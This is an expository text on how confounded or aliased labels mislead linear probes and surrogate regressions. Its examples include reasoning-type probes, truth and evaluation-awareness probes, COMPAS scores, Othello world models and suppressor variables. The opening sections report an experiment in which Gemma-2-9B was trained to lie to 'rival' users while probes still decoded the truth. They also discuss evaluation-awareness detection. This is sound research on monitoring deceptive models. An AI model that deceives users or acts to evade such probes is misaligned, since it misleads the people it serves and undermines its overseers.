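Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, and the first probe's low AUROC did not show that the model had learned to hide or erase it.

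The truth equals the prescribed answer when the user is an ally and its opposite when the user is a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can match the truth in both cases, so the mixed probe can't work by combining them that way. It also isn't the ally probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong.

Aliasing doesn't determine which interpretation will fit a particular network. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit. Their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth, even though the fitting labels were just as ambiguous. The result also depends on the layer. In the lying Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe still ranked the truth correctly at layer 16 of 42 and reversed only in later layers. This fits an earlier finding from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge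 from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). In models trained to make errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, probes in the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model didn't.

A third label remains confounded in the Gemma experiment. The model's actual answer almost always matched the one the rules prescribed, so an inverted probe could be tracking either. Only trials on which the model errs could separate them.

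The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. More ally trials could not have separated the labels, but the extra data may account for part of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000. The mixed probe also needs rival trials labelled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model not yet caught lying may not have.

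The other limit is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may be decoding a copy of the prompt. In a second version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. With Gemma-2-9B this time instructed to deceive, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so the finding that a model can lie perfectly while a probe decodes the truth perfectly holds only when the prompt states the bit.

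### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare, and interpret differences in AUROC as differences in what the network represents. Aliasing makes this risky, because each new probe can fit a different mixture of the aliased labels.

Jayabahu tested 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. A truth probe fitted on ally trials under one version and then frozen had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted to each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000.

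The gap was largest for one version, where both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, so perfect validation on ally trials gave no basis for choosing between them. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread, since the refitted probe had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080 on two versions that both produced lies on about 80 percent of rival trials.

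### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, investigated the claim that language models represent deduction, induction and abduction separately. Deduction applies rules, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. Researchers often conclude that a model separates the three if a linear probe can predict from its activations which kind a task requires.

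The study used 750 tasks and the language model Qwen3-14B. All 250 deductive tasks came from the LogiQA 2.0 dataset, all 250 inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge, and all 250 abductive tasks from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a probe classified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

A probe for the dataset also had 100 percent accuracy, which was guaranteed because the dataset and reasoning labels group the examples identically. Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies, and say that if they are equal, the reasoning probe may be detecting the source dataset. That warning is useful, but when the labels always agree, the second probe adds no evidence, and readers could see the same problem from the list of tasks.

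They next tried to predict the kind of reasoning from the number of answer options alone, and reported 33.3 percent accuracy. This figure is odd because only the abductive tasks have two options, so a classifier that called every two-option task abductive and every four-option task deductive should be right on 500 of the 750 tasks, or 67 percent. A probe restricted to the four-option tasks still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. But those two datasets differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the intended kind of reasoning.

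In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues regressed the activations on the dataset, the number of options and the response length, then trained a probe on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent; guessing would give 33.3 percent. They concluded that format explained the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

Regressing an activation on dataset labels predicts the average activation for each dataset. Subtracting these predictions leaves residuals that average zero within each dataset, and therefore within each kind of reasoning, because each dataset corresponds to one kind.

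A linear probe can't do anything with classes that have the same average. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves this for any convex loss, which includes the loss that logistic regression minimises. Let r be the residual activation and b + W·r the probe's scores. For tasks of class i,

average of loss(b + W·r, i) ≥ loss(b + W·average(r), i) = loss(b, i)

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The second step holds because r averages zero in every class. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs b therefore does at least as well as one that uses them. With three equally common classes, the best constant probe gives each class a probability of one third.

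This proof holds whatever the network represents. Suppose one entry of the activation recorded the kind of reasoning perfectly, with 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Subtracting the dataset averages would turn every value into zero. An entry that recorded only the name of the dataset would have the same values and so the same residuals. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients and so leaves a trace of each difference, but the probe's 33.5 percent accuracy suggests that it could not use that trace.

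Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whether or not the network has separate representations of reasoning, so the fall cannot show that it lacks them. For the same reason, the evidence cannot determine whether the original claim is true or whether probes detect task format, as the title claims. According to the study's limitations section, including the dataset in the regression may have removed genuine signal, and an alternative is to control only for the number of options and response length. That would remove less, but any remaining accuracy could still come from vocabulary or subject matter.

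Researchers can detect this problem before running a network. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) advise neuroscientists to put the variables of an experiment's design through the same analysis as the real measurements. Here, the researcher would replace each activation with a code for the kind of reasoning. The probe's accuracy would be perfect before the regression and at chance after it, which would show that the test cannot detect the representation it is meant to find.

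A correction that removes bias does not necessarily solve the identification problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that regressing out a nuisance variable from a whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance. For example, if the residuals of a class average zero overall and the held-out ones average slightly above zero, the training ones must average slightly below it, so the probe learns the wrong direction. Estimating the regression separately in each round of cross-validation removed the bias in their tests. It would not help with the three datasets, where the nuisance variable accounts for every difference between the classes.

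### The other evidence about reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues also argue that ARC questions probably involve a mixture of reasoning types, so perfect accuracy suggests that the probe detects which dataset a question came from. This argument is better than the residual test because it relies on questions whose reasoning type differs from their dataset's label. If some ARC questions require deduction, a probe for deduction should not group them all with induction. Applying the argument would require labeling the reasoning in individual questions, which the study did not do.

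In a separate test, Sahoo and colleagues compared embeddings of the model's written answers with embeddings of descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and assigned each answer to the most similar description. The assigned kind matched the intended kind 42.5 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. They infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But if they scored all 750 answers, the agreement is more than five standard errors above chance. They also don't report testing the method on answers whose kind of reasoning was already known, so the low agreement could mean that the model reasons uniformly or that the measure is crude. The excess over chance could reflect the answers' subject matter.

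They also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. On 15 tasks the model had got wrong, steering along the difference between two class averages produced correct answers 40.0 percent of the time, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, giving p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286.

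This is weak evidence that the direction has no special effect. The difference is only 6 correct answers against 4.75, and p could have fallen below 0.05 only if the chosen direction had beaten all 20 random ones. Even a clear increase in correct answers would have been ambiguous, because it would not necessarily mean a different kind of reasoning, and because the difference between class averages is also the difference between dataset averages.

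### Crossed conditions

To separate two labels, a researcher needs examples of their different combinations. Two binary labels have four combinations. Sahoo and colleagues' design has nine combinations of dataset and reasoning, but only three contain any tasks.

Work on truth probes shows what crossing adds. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler modelled the activation for a statement as

activation = average + τ·G + τp·P

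where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, and P is one that reverses under negation. With affirmative statements alone, p is always 1, so the data reveal only the sum G + P. Negated statements reveal G − P. Averaging the two gives G, and half their difference gives P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) follows this design by writing each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated.

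If P is longer than G, a probe along G + P ranks false negated statements above true ones. Which of the two is longer can depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more.

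*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. The two labels usually agree, so Lu looked through four models' answers to maths and film questions for answers that the model had confidently misjudged. Lu trained probes only on correctness labels in one subject and tested them on the misjudged answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes followed the model's judgement and tended to score wrong answers the model had judged correct above right answers it had judged wrong. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the results don't show how common such misjudgements are.

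Researchers can also construct the missing combinations of labels. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studied probes for detecting whether Llama-3.1-8B is being tested or used normally. The standard training data pair benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, so the context and format labels always agree. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests.

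| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the format. The new design separates context from format but not from source, because all the normal-use prompts came from one collection, ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did. The second probe may therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT requests, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) goes too far in describing it as recovering a genuine context signal.

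A crossed dataset also has to stay balanced when the researcher splits it. Görgen and colleagues describe an experiment with four runs, two with condition A before B and two with B before A. Suppose the measurement is always 10 for the first item and 20 for the second, whatever the condition. Both conditions then average 15. If the researcher holds out one A-first run, A averages 16.7 in the other three and B averages 13.3, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The predictions are also wrong when any other run is held out, so accuracy is 0 percent. Holding out one run of each order together restores the expected 50 percent.

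### Answer codes, several sources and frozen probes

Crossing can be easy when the aliased label is an output symbol. In a simpler version of Jayabahu's game, the model answers with the digit 0 or 1, so on ally trials the digit is the same as the true bit. The main version has the model answer with one of two letters, and draws a new pair of letters and a new assignment on every trial. The correlation between the prescribed answer and which letter came first in the alphabet was at most 0.05 in absolute value. In one model, separate probes decoded the letter's position and the true bit from the final layer, with AUROCs of 0.975 and 1.000 respectively.

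For a concept such as deduction, the researcher needs several datasets per class and should hold out whole datasets for testing. A probe that memorised the style of two deductive datasets should not recognise a third, unless all three share some feature such as a long introductory passage. The same formats should therefore occur in every class. Sahoo and colleagues suggest the stricter approach of comparing kinds of reasoning within a single dataset.

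To learn whether a representation changes between conditions, researchers should test one frozen probe on every condition and report its results alongside those of refitted probes. For example, *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe in one language model, using true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, together with their negations. The probe had AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00 when tested without refitting on held-out statements in 15 models.

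A frozen probe can fail even when the information can still be decoded. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that stated the bit. Its AUROC fell to 0.282 where the model had to infer the bit, although refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe's success also doesn't prove that the representation is unchanged. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* shows that testing a decoder in a context it wasn't trained on can falsely suggest a representation that doesn't depend on context. For example, suppose a network records a bit along one direction in the first condition and along another in the second, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. A probe frozen on the first direction still gets 30 percent of its original signal in the second condition, so without noise its AUROC is 1 in both conditions.

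## Checking the shape of the relation

A surrogate can include every attribute a network uses and still give weight to one the network doesn't use. This happens when the surrogate assumes the wrong shape for a relation and the unused attribute correlates with the part of that relation the surrogate can't fit.

### A curve credited to the wrong attribute

Suppose a network uses two inputs to rate how urgently a machine needs inspection. The first, x, is the machine's temperature relative to normal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, z, is a warning flag that a separate system sets to 1 whenever x is below −0.5 or above 0.5. The network outputs x² and ignores z, so changing z alone would not affect the output.

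A researcher runs the network on temperatures spread evenly from −1 to 1 and regresses the output on x and z. The coefficient is 0 on x and 0.5 on z, and the R² is about 0.70. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error on z is 0.003, and the sandwich formula gives the same figure. The researcher would conclude that the network uses the flag and ignores the temperature, when it does the opposite.

The slope on x is zero because the two halves of the curve cancel, as they did without the flag. The average output is 7/12 when the flag is on and 1/12 when it is off, and the difference, 1/2, is the coefficient on z. This is omitted-variable bias, but the omitted variable is x², the square of an attribute the researcher has recorded.

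If the researcher fits the same regression to positive temperatures only, the coefficient on x is 1, the coefficient on z is 0, and the R² is 0.94. On negative temperatures, the coefficient on x is −1 and the coefficient on z is again 0. Reweighting the inputs would also reveal that the coefficients are unstable.

Restricting the range doesn't always give the right coefficient for z. It works here because the flag switches exactly halfway between 0 and 1. If it switched at 0.7, the regression on positive temperatures would give z a coefficient of about 0.18. Adding x² to the regression works in all these cases, giving a coefficient of 1 on x², coefficients of 0 on x and z, and an R² of 1.

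### Age and race in COMPAS scores

A similar problem arose in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS isn't a neural network. Its vendor, Northpointe, describes it as a regression on transformed attributes but keeps the exact formula secret, so outsiders have fitted surrogates to the scores.

One of these comes from ProPublica's 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicted whether a defendant's COMPAS score was low (1 to 4) or medium to high (5 to 10). Its inputs were race, gender, age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

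The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so being Black multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure matches the change in probability for the regression's baseline group, from about 18 percent to 26 percent.

The regression put age into three groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it assumed that the effect of age was constant within each group and changed only at the boundaries. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that this was a poor approximation, particularly for young defendants, and could make race look important when it wasn't. Their 2018 preprint of the same title had mistakenly said that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, although ProPublica's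 table and the preprint's own replication both show the age groups. The published version corrects the mistake.

Rudin and colleagues had to find the real shape without any of the answers about work, education or drug use from the long questionnaire that COMPAS draws on. An ordinary regression of the score on age could absorb the effect of any missing answer correlated with age. They raise this objection to both ProPublica's regression and a more flexible surrogate that Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS, since a flexible curve corrects the shape but doesn't supply the missing answers.

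They looked at the lowest scores rather than the averages. According to Northpointe's guide, only two attributes can lower a score: the defendant's age and age at first arrest. A defendant who had no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one, and who had the least risky answer to every other question should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data contain such people at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of score against age shows the effect of age alone, whatever the missing answers are correlated with.

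The edge was curved, although the formula in Northpointe's guide is linear in age and should have produced a straight line. For the general risk score, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year lowered the raw score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 from then to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The decline was much steeper for the violent risk score, at 0.205 points a year until about age 22.

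The lower edge could also have curved because the data contain more young people, and a larger group tends to have more extreme scores. In the preprint, sampling at most 150 people of each age hardly changed the curve. At many ages, several people on the edge also had exactly the same raw score, as one would expect if they all had the minimum.

On this curve, a 26-year-old gets about 0.78 more points than a 44-year-old, although ProPublica's regression put both in the same age group. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each age group, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

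Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error for the general score, in raw points.

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

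Results for the violent score were similar. They hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" given age and criminal history.

The small drop in error is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Adding a yes-or-no attribute to a linear regression lowers the mean squared error by the square of the attribute's coefficient times the variance in the attribute that the other inputs don't explain, which can't exceed 0.25. In the linear model, the error fell from 0.328 to 0.316. If a single attribute for being Black caused the whole drop, its coefficient would be at least about 0.22 points, the same as the effect of being four years younger for defendants under 33. An effect that size could matter to a defendant, but it wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the missing answers about work and education are probably correlated with race too.

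The comparison also doesn't show how much of ProPublica's 0.477 came from the age groups, because it uses the raw score and a different set of attributes. Refitting ProPublica's regression with a smooth age curve would be a more direct test.

In 2016, Northpointe had already called ProPublica's regressions misspecified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* said that the regression was meant to find a relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend, and that the other factors couldn't explain the gap in scores. This clarifies the regression's purpose but doesn't defend its shape. The regression shows only that the other factors, in the form ProPublica entered them, can't explain the gap.

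Northpointe also responded to the later critique, calling the guide's formula "a clearly informal description" and saying that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly, and pointed out that the "informal description" is an equation. The curved edge is good evidence against the published formula, but the conclusion about race is much less certain. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their hypotheses without access to the real formula.

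### Effects that leak from one attribute to another

Even if no single attribute has a curved effect, a surrogate can have the wrong shape because the effect of one attribute depends on another. Suppose a network scores essays on history and science, written in a plain, formal or technical style. It gives 10 points to technical science essays and 0 to everything else, so it never distinguishes formal from plain. The sample has equal numbers of history and science essays, in these styles:

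| Topic | Plain | Formal | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Science | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The researcher regresses the score on topic and style, with plain style as the baseline. Formal style gets a coefficient of −3.7, although changing a plain essay to a formal one would never change its score. The regression includes every attribute, and topic has only two values, so the regression can't get the shape of topic's own effect wrong.

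The regression goes wrong because it has only one coefficient for technical style. Most history essays are plain or technical, and these two styles score the same, which pulls the coefficient towards 0. Most science essays are formal or technical, and the technical ones score 10 points more than the formal ones. The regression therefore gives technical style 3.2 points and lowers the coefficient on formal style to account for part of the remaining gap in science.

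Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call this error contamination bias. In such a regression, the coefficient on attribute k equals

E[λₖₖ(W) · τₖ(W)] + Σ E[λₖⱼ(W) · τⱼ(W)]

where W stands for the controls, τₖ(W) is the effect of attribute k at a given value of the controls, and the sum covers all the other attributes j. The weights λₖₖ average 1, so the first term is a weighted average of attribute k's own effects. The second term is the contamination. Its weights average 0 for each of the other attributes, so contamination disappears if the effects of those attributes are the same everywhere.

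For formal style, the weight on the effect of technical style is +0.74 in history and −0.74 in science. The effect of technical style is 0 in history and 10 in science, so the contamination is ½ × (0.74 × 0 − 0.74 × 10), or −3.7. If technical style added 10 points in both topics, the two terms would cancel.

With only one yes-or-no attribute of interest, there is no second term. The coefficient is an average of that attribute's effects with non-negative weights, provided the controls are flexible enough. This isn't guaranteed for a surrogate with several attributes, even if the controls remove all omitted-variable bias.

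Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed nine published applications and found meaningful contamination in observational studies. Contamination was more limited in experiments because the chance of receiving each treatment varied less with the controls. A researcher who can choose a network's inputs can eliminate that variation by using the same mix of styles for both topics. If the sample is fixed, the researcher can add the products of style and topic to the regression, which gives exactly the right effects in this example. The researcher can also drop the technical essays and compare formal with plain essays on the same topic.

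### The Othello board that linear probes missed

A missing product can also cause the opposite error, where a linear probe misses something that the network represents linearly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. They then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

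The linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but used the "mine" and "yours" labels from the earlier example. The highest accuracy at any layer rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent.

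The reason is that colour is a product of two things the network tracks. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with both m and t. A linear probe that has access to both can therefore do no better than guess the colour. A two-layer nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it can succeed with the original labels.

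The failed probe's accuracy is also consistent with this account. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time, close to the 75.0 percent that Nanda and colleagues found. So the failed probe probably had good information about which squares have discs and almost none about their colours.

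A researcher who tries many ways of coding a label may find one that fits by chance, or one so elaborate that the probe's success reflects the coding rather than the network. The Othello result is less open to these problems because the new coding adds only whose turn it is, and researchers had a good reason to try it, since the network has to predict moves for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the coding works well even in a network with a single layer.

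Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They changed its activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions to flip a disc, then compared the moves it predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged.

### When the wrong shape does no harm

A straight line can sometimes identify the right attributes even when the true relation is curved. Results by Ruud, and by Li and Duan, in the 1980s give conditions for this. The output must depend on the attributes only through one weighted sum:

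Y = g(w·X)

where w is the list of true weights and g can be a curve or a jump. The inputs must also have an elliptical distribution, meaning that combinations of attributes with the same probability density lie on ellipses (or their equivalent in more dimensions) with the same centre and shape. The normal distribution is the best-known example. The least-squares slopes then converge to

β* = c · w, with c = covariance(g(w·X), w·X) / variance(w·X)

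Each slope is the true weight multiplied by the same number c, so the fit gets the ratios between weights right as long as c isn't zero. An attribute with a true weight of zero gets a slope of zero, even if it correlates with attributes the network uses.

The proof relies on the fact that, under an elliptical distribution, the average of each attribute among inputs with the same value of w·X is a linear function of that value. Each attribute's covariance with the output is therefore c times its covariance with w·X. Regressing w·X on the attributes gives slopes of exactly w, so regressing the output on them gives slopes of c times w.

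For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. It ignores x₃, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. If all three attributes are jointly normal with variance 1, and x₂ is uncorrelated with the others, the linear surrogate's slopes converge to 0.36, 0.18 and 0. Its R² of 0.64 is lower than the 0.70 of the regression that gave weight to the warning flag, but it weights the right attributes in the right proportions.

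The flag example meets the condition on the output, since x² depends on a single weighted sum with a weight of 1 on x and 0 on z. It fails the condition on the inputs because the flag's average value at a given temperature would have to be a linear function of temperature, but the flag is 1 at both ends of the range and 0 in the middle. With elliptical inputs, for example if z were instead an attribute correlated and jointly normal with x, the slope on z would correctly be zero, but c would be zero too, so the surrogate would still miss the dependence on x.

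The essay network also meets the condition on the output. If technical style and science each have a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, the sum reaches 2 only for technical science essays, and g can jump from 0 to 10 there. The inputs fail the other condition, because the share of essays in formal style is 18 percent where the sum is 0, 45 percent where it is 1 and 0 percent where it is 2, and these shares don't fall on a straight line. The regression can therefore give formal style a nonzero coefficient even though its true weight is 0.

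Othello colours also depend on a single sum, m + t, which is 2 or −2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. But c is zero, as it is for x² on a symmetrical range, so a linear probe can't recover the colour. COMPAS probably meets neither condition, since race is a category and the score seems to add up several attributes after applying a separate nonlinear transformation to some of them.

If one weighted sum of continuous attributes determines the output, a researcher who can generate inputs can make the result apply by drawing the attributes from a normal distribution. Drawing the attributes independently is enough to give an ignored attribute a slope of zero, whatever the shape of the relation, but it doesn't guarantee that the slopes on the other attributes have the right ratios.

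### Ramsey's RESET test

The standard econometric test for a wrong shape is Ramsey's RESET (regression equation specification error test). It has three steps:

1. Fit the regression and calculate its prediction ŷ for each input.
2. Fit the regression again with ŷ² as an extra attribute, and often ŷ³ as well.
3. Test whether the coefficients on the extra attributes differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain.

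The test needs few extra terms because ŷ² contains the squares and products of all the attributes, combined in proportions set by the original coefficients. With dozens of attributes, adding every square and product separately would take hundreds of terms.

Those proportions are also its weakness. In the flag example, the coefficient on x is zero, so the prediction is 1/12 + z/2 and takes only two values, 1/12 and 7/12. A straight line can pass through any two points, so ŷ² is an exact linear function of ŷ:

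ŷ² = (2/3)ŷ − 7/144

The same is true of ŷ³ and every other power. Adding them gives the regression no new information, so RESET can't detect the curve. If the researcher draws temperatures at random, the estimated coefficient on x will differ slightly from zero, and a test with several powers may then detect the curve. Researchers shouldn't rely on this, because it depends on chance.

RESET can fail even when the predictions take many values. In the earlier network that outputs x² + 3z, the surrogate also gives x a coefficient of zero, so its predictions depend only on z. Powers of those predictions can reveal a curve in z but not the one in x. More generally, RESET is poor at detecting curves in attributes to which the surrogate gives little or no weight. It does work on the x² network when the temperatures are all positive, because ŷ is then a sloping line in x and ŷ² contains x².

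RESET also misses an omitted variable when the average output is a linear function of the recorded attributes, as in the earlier regression on B for a network that uses only A. Because researchers can run networks on very large samples, the test will often reject a surrogate over curvature too slight to matter. It is more useful to measure how much the coefficients change when the surrogate is allowed to curve.

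### Flexible terms and flexible models

The simplest way to let a surrogate fit curved relations is to add squares and products of the attributes. A square can fit a single bend, and a product can capture an effect that depends on another attribute. For more complicated curves, researchers can use splines, which join short lines or curves end to end. The reconstructed age curve for COMPAS is a spline made of straight pieces. Splitting age into a few broad groups, as ProPublica did, is cruder because it hides all variation within a group.

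The number of terms grows quickly. With 16 attributes, there are 16 squares and 120 products of two different attributes. Researchers can instead fit a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to the same attributes and compare its R² on held-out inputs with that of the linear surrogate. For the network that outputs x² and ignores the flag, the figures with ample data would be:

| Attributes | Linear fit | Flexible fit |
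|---|---|---|
| x only | 0 | 1.00 |
| z only | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| x and z | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The gap in the last row shows that the linear surrogate has the wrong shape. Temperature alone is enough to predict the output (first row), but the flag alone is not (second row).

If the flexible model is no better than the linear one and both fit badly, the more likely problem is a missing attribute. For example, if a flexible model of the network that outputs A were fitted using only B, its R² would be 0.64, the same as the straight line's. A flexible model can also fit badly because it had too little training data.

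Flexible models are better at rejecting a surrogate than at showing which attributes a network uses. In the original data, the flag always follows the temperature. A network that computed

x² + z − (1 if x is more than one half from zero, otherwise 0)

would give the same output on every input in the sample, even though it uses the flag. Adding x² to the regression gives z a coefficient of zero because the regression then fits perfectly with a smooth curve and no use of the flag, but these data can't rule out the more complicated network.

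Rudin and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared models of COMPAS with and without race. They rightly say that an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, but an equally accurate model without race wouldn't prove the opposite either. They cite a separate analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which looked for the models that depend most and least on race among all those that approximate COMPAS well. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting one coefficient, because it shows how uncertain the answer remains given the data.

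A researcher who can run the inspection network can settle the question by keeping the temperature at 0.8, switching the flag off, and checking whether the output stays at 0.64. In the more complicated network, it would fall to −0.36.

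## Reading the fitted weights

A probe or surrogate can have the right functional form and predict perfectly, and still put a large weight on a feature that on its own carries no information about the target. The weight describes how to combine the feature with the others, not how the feature alone relates to the target.

### A large weight on pure noise

Suppose a probe reads two entries of a network's activation,

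x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where s is the concept the researcher wants to detect and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect probe is x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so its weights are 1 and −1. Someone who took weights for importance would conclude that the two entries matter equally and that a high x₂ is evidence against the concept. In fact x₂ is uncorrelated with s and can't predict it at all. It gets a weight because subtracting it removes the disturbance from x₁, which raises the R² from 0.5 to 1. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

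The size of the weight isn't informative either, because it depends on the scale of x₂. If x₂ recorded the disturbance at a tenth of its actual size, the perfect probe would give x₂ a weight of −10.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case. A disease marker might have a different normal level in men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it gives sex a weight, and a clinician reading the weights could wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

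### From weights to a pattern

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) restate in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ. For a single probe,

pattern = Σw / variance(w·x)

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one input and the probe's output, so the pattern contains the slopes from regressing each input on the output. In the example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives

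Σw = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0)

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), and the suppressor gets nothing. Rescaling x₂ would not change that.

If the concept is a yes-or-no label and the researcher fits the probe by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the two classes' average activations. Li and Kim's simple probes for grammaticality used the same direction.

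But the pattern is a poor guide to what a network uses. In the earlier example, the network outputs A and ignores B, which has a correlation of 0.8 with A. A surrogate fitted to both attributes has the correct weights, 1 for A and 0 for B. Its pattern is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and 0.8 is also the weight B received in the regression that left out A.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Suppressors affect many explanation methods besides raw weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived the importance that several methods assign to a suppressor in a similar two-feature problem. One of them, permutation importance, measures how much the error grows when a feature is shuffled across the inputs. In the example above, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4. Gradients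 also assigned importance to the suppressor, but the pattern did not.

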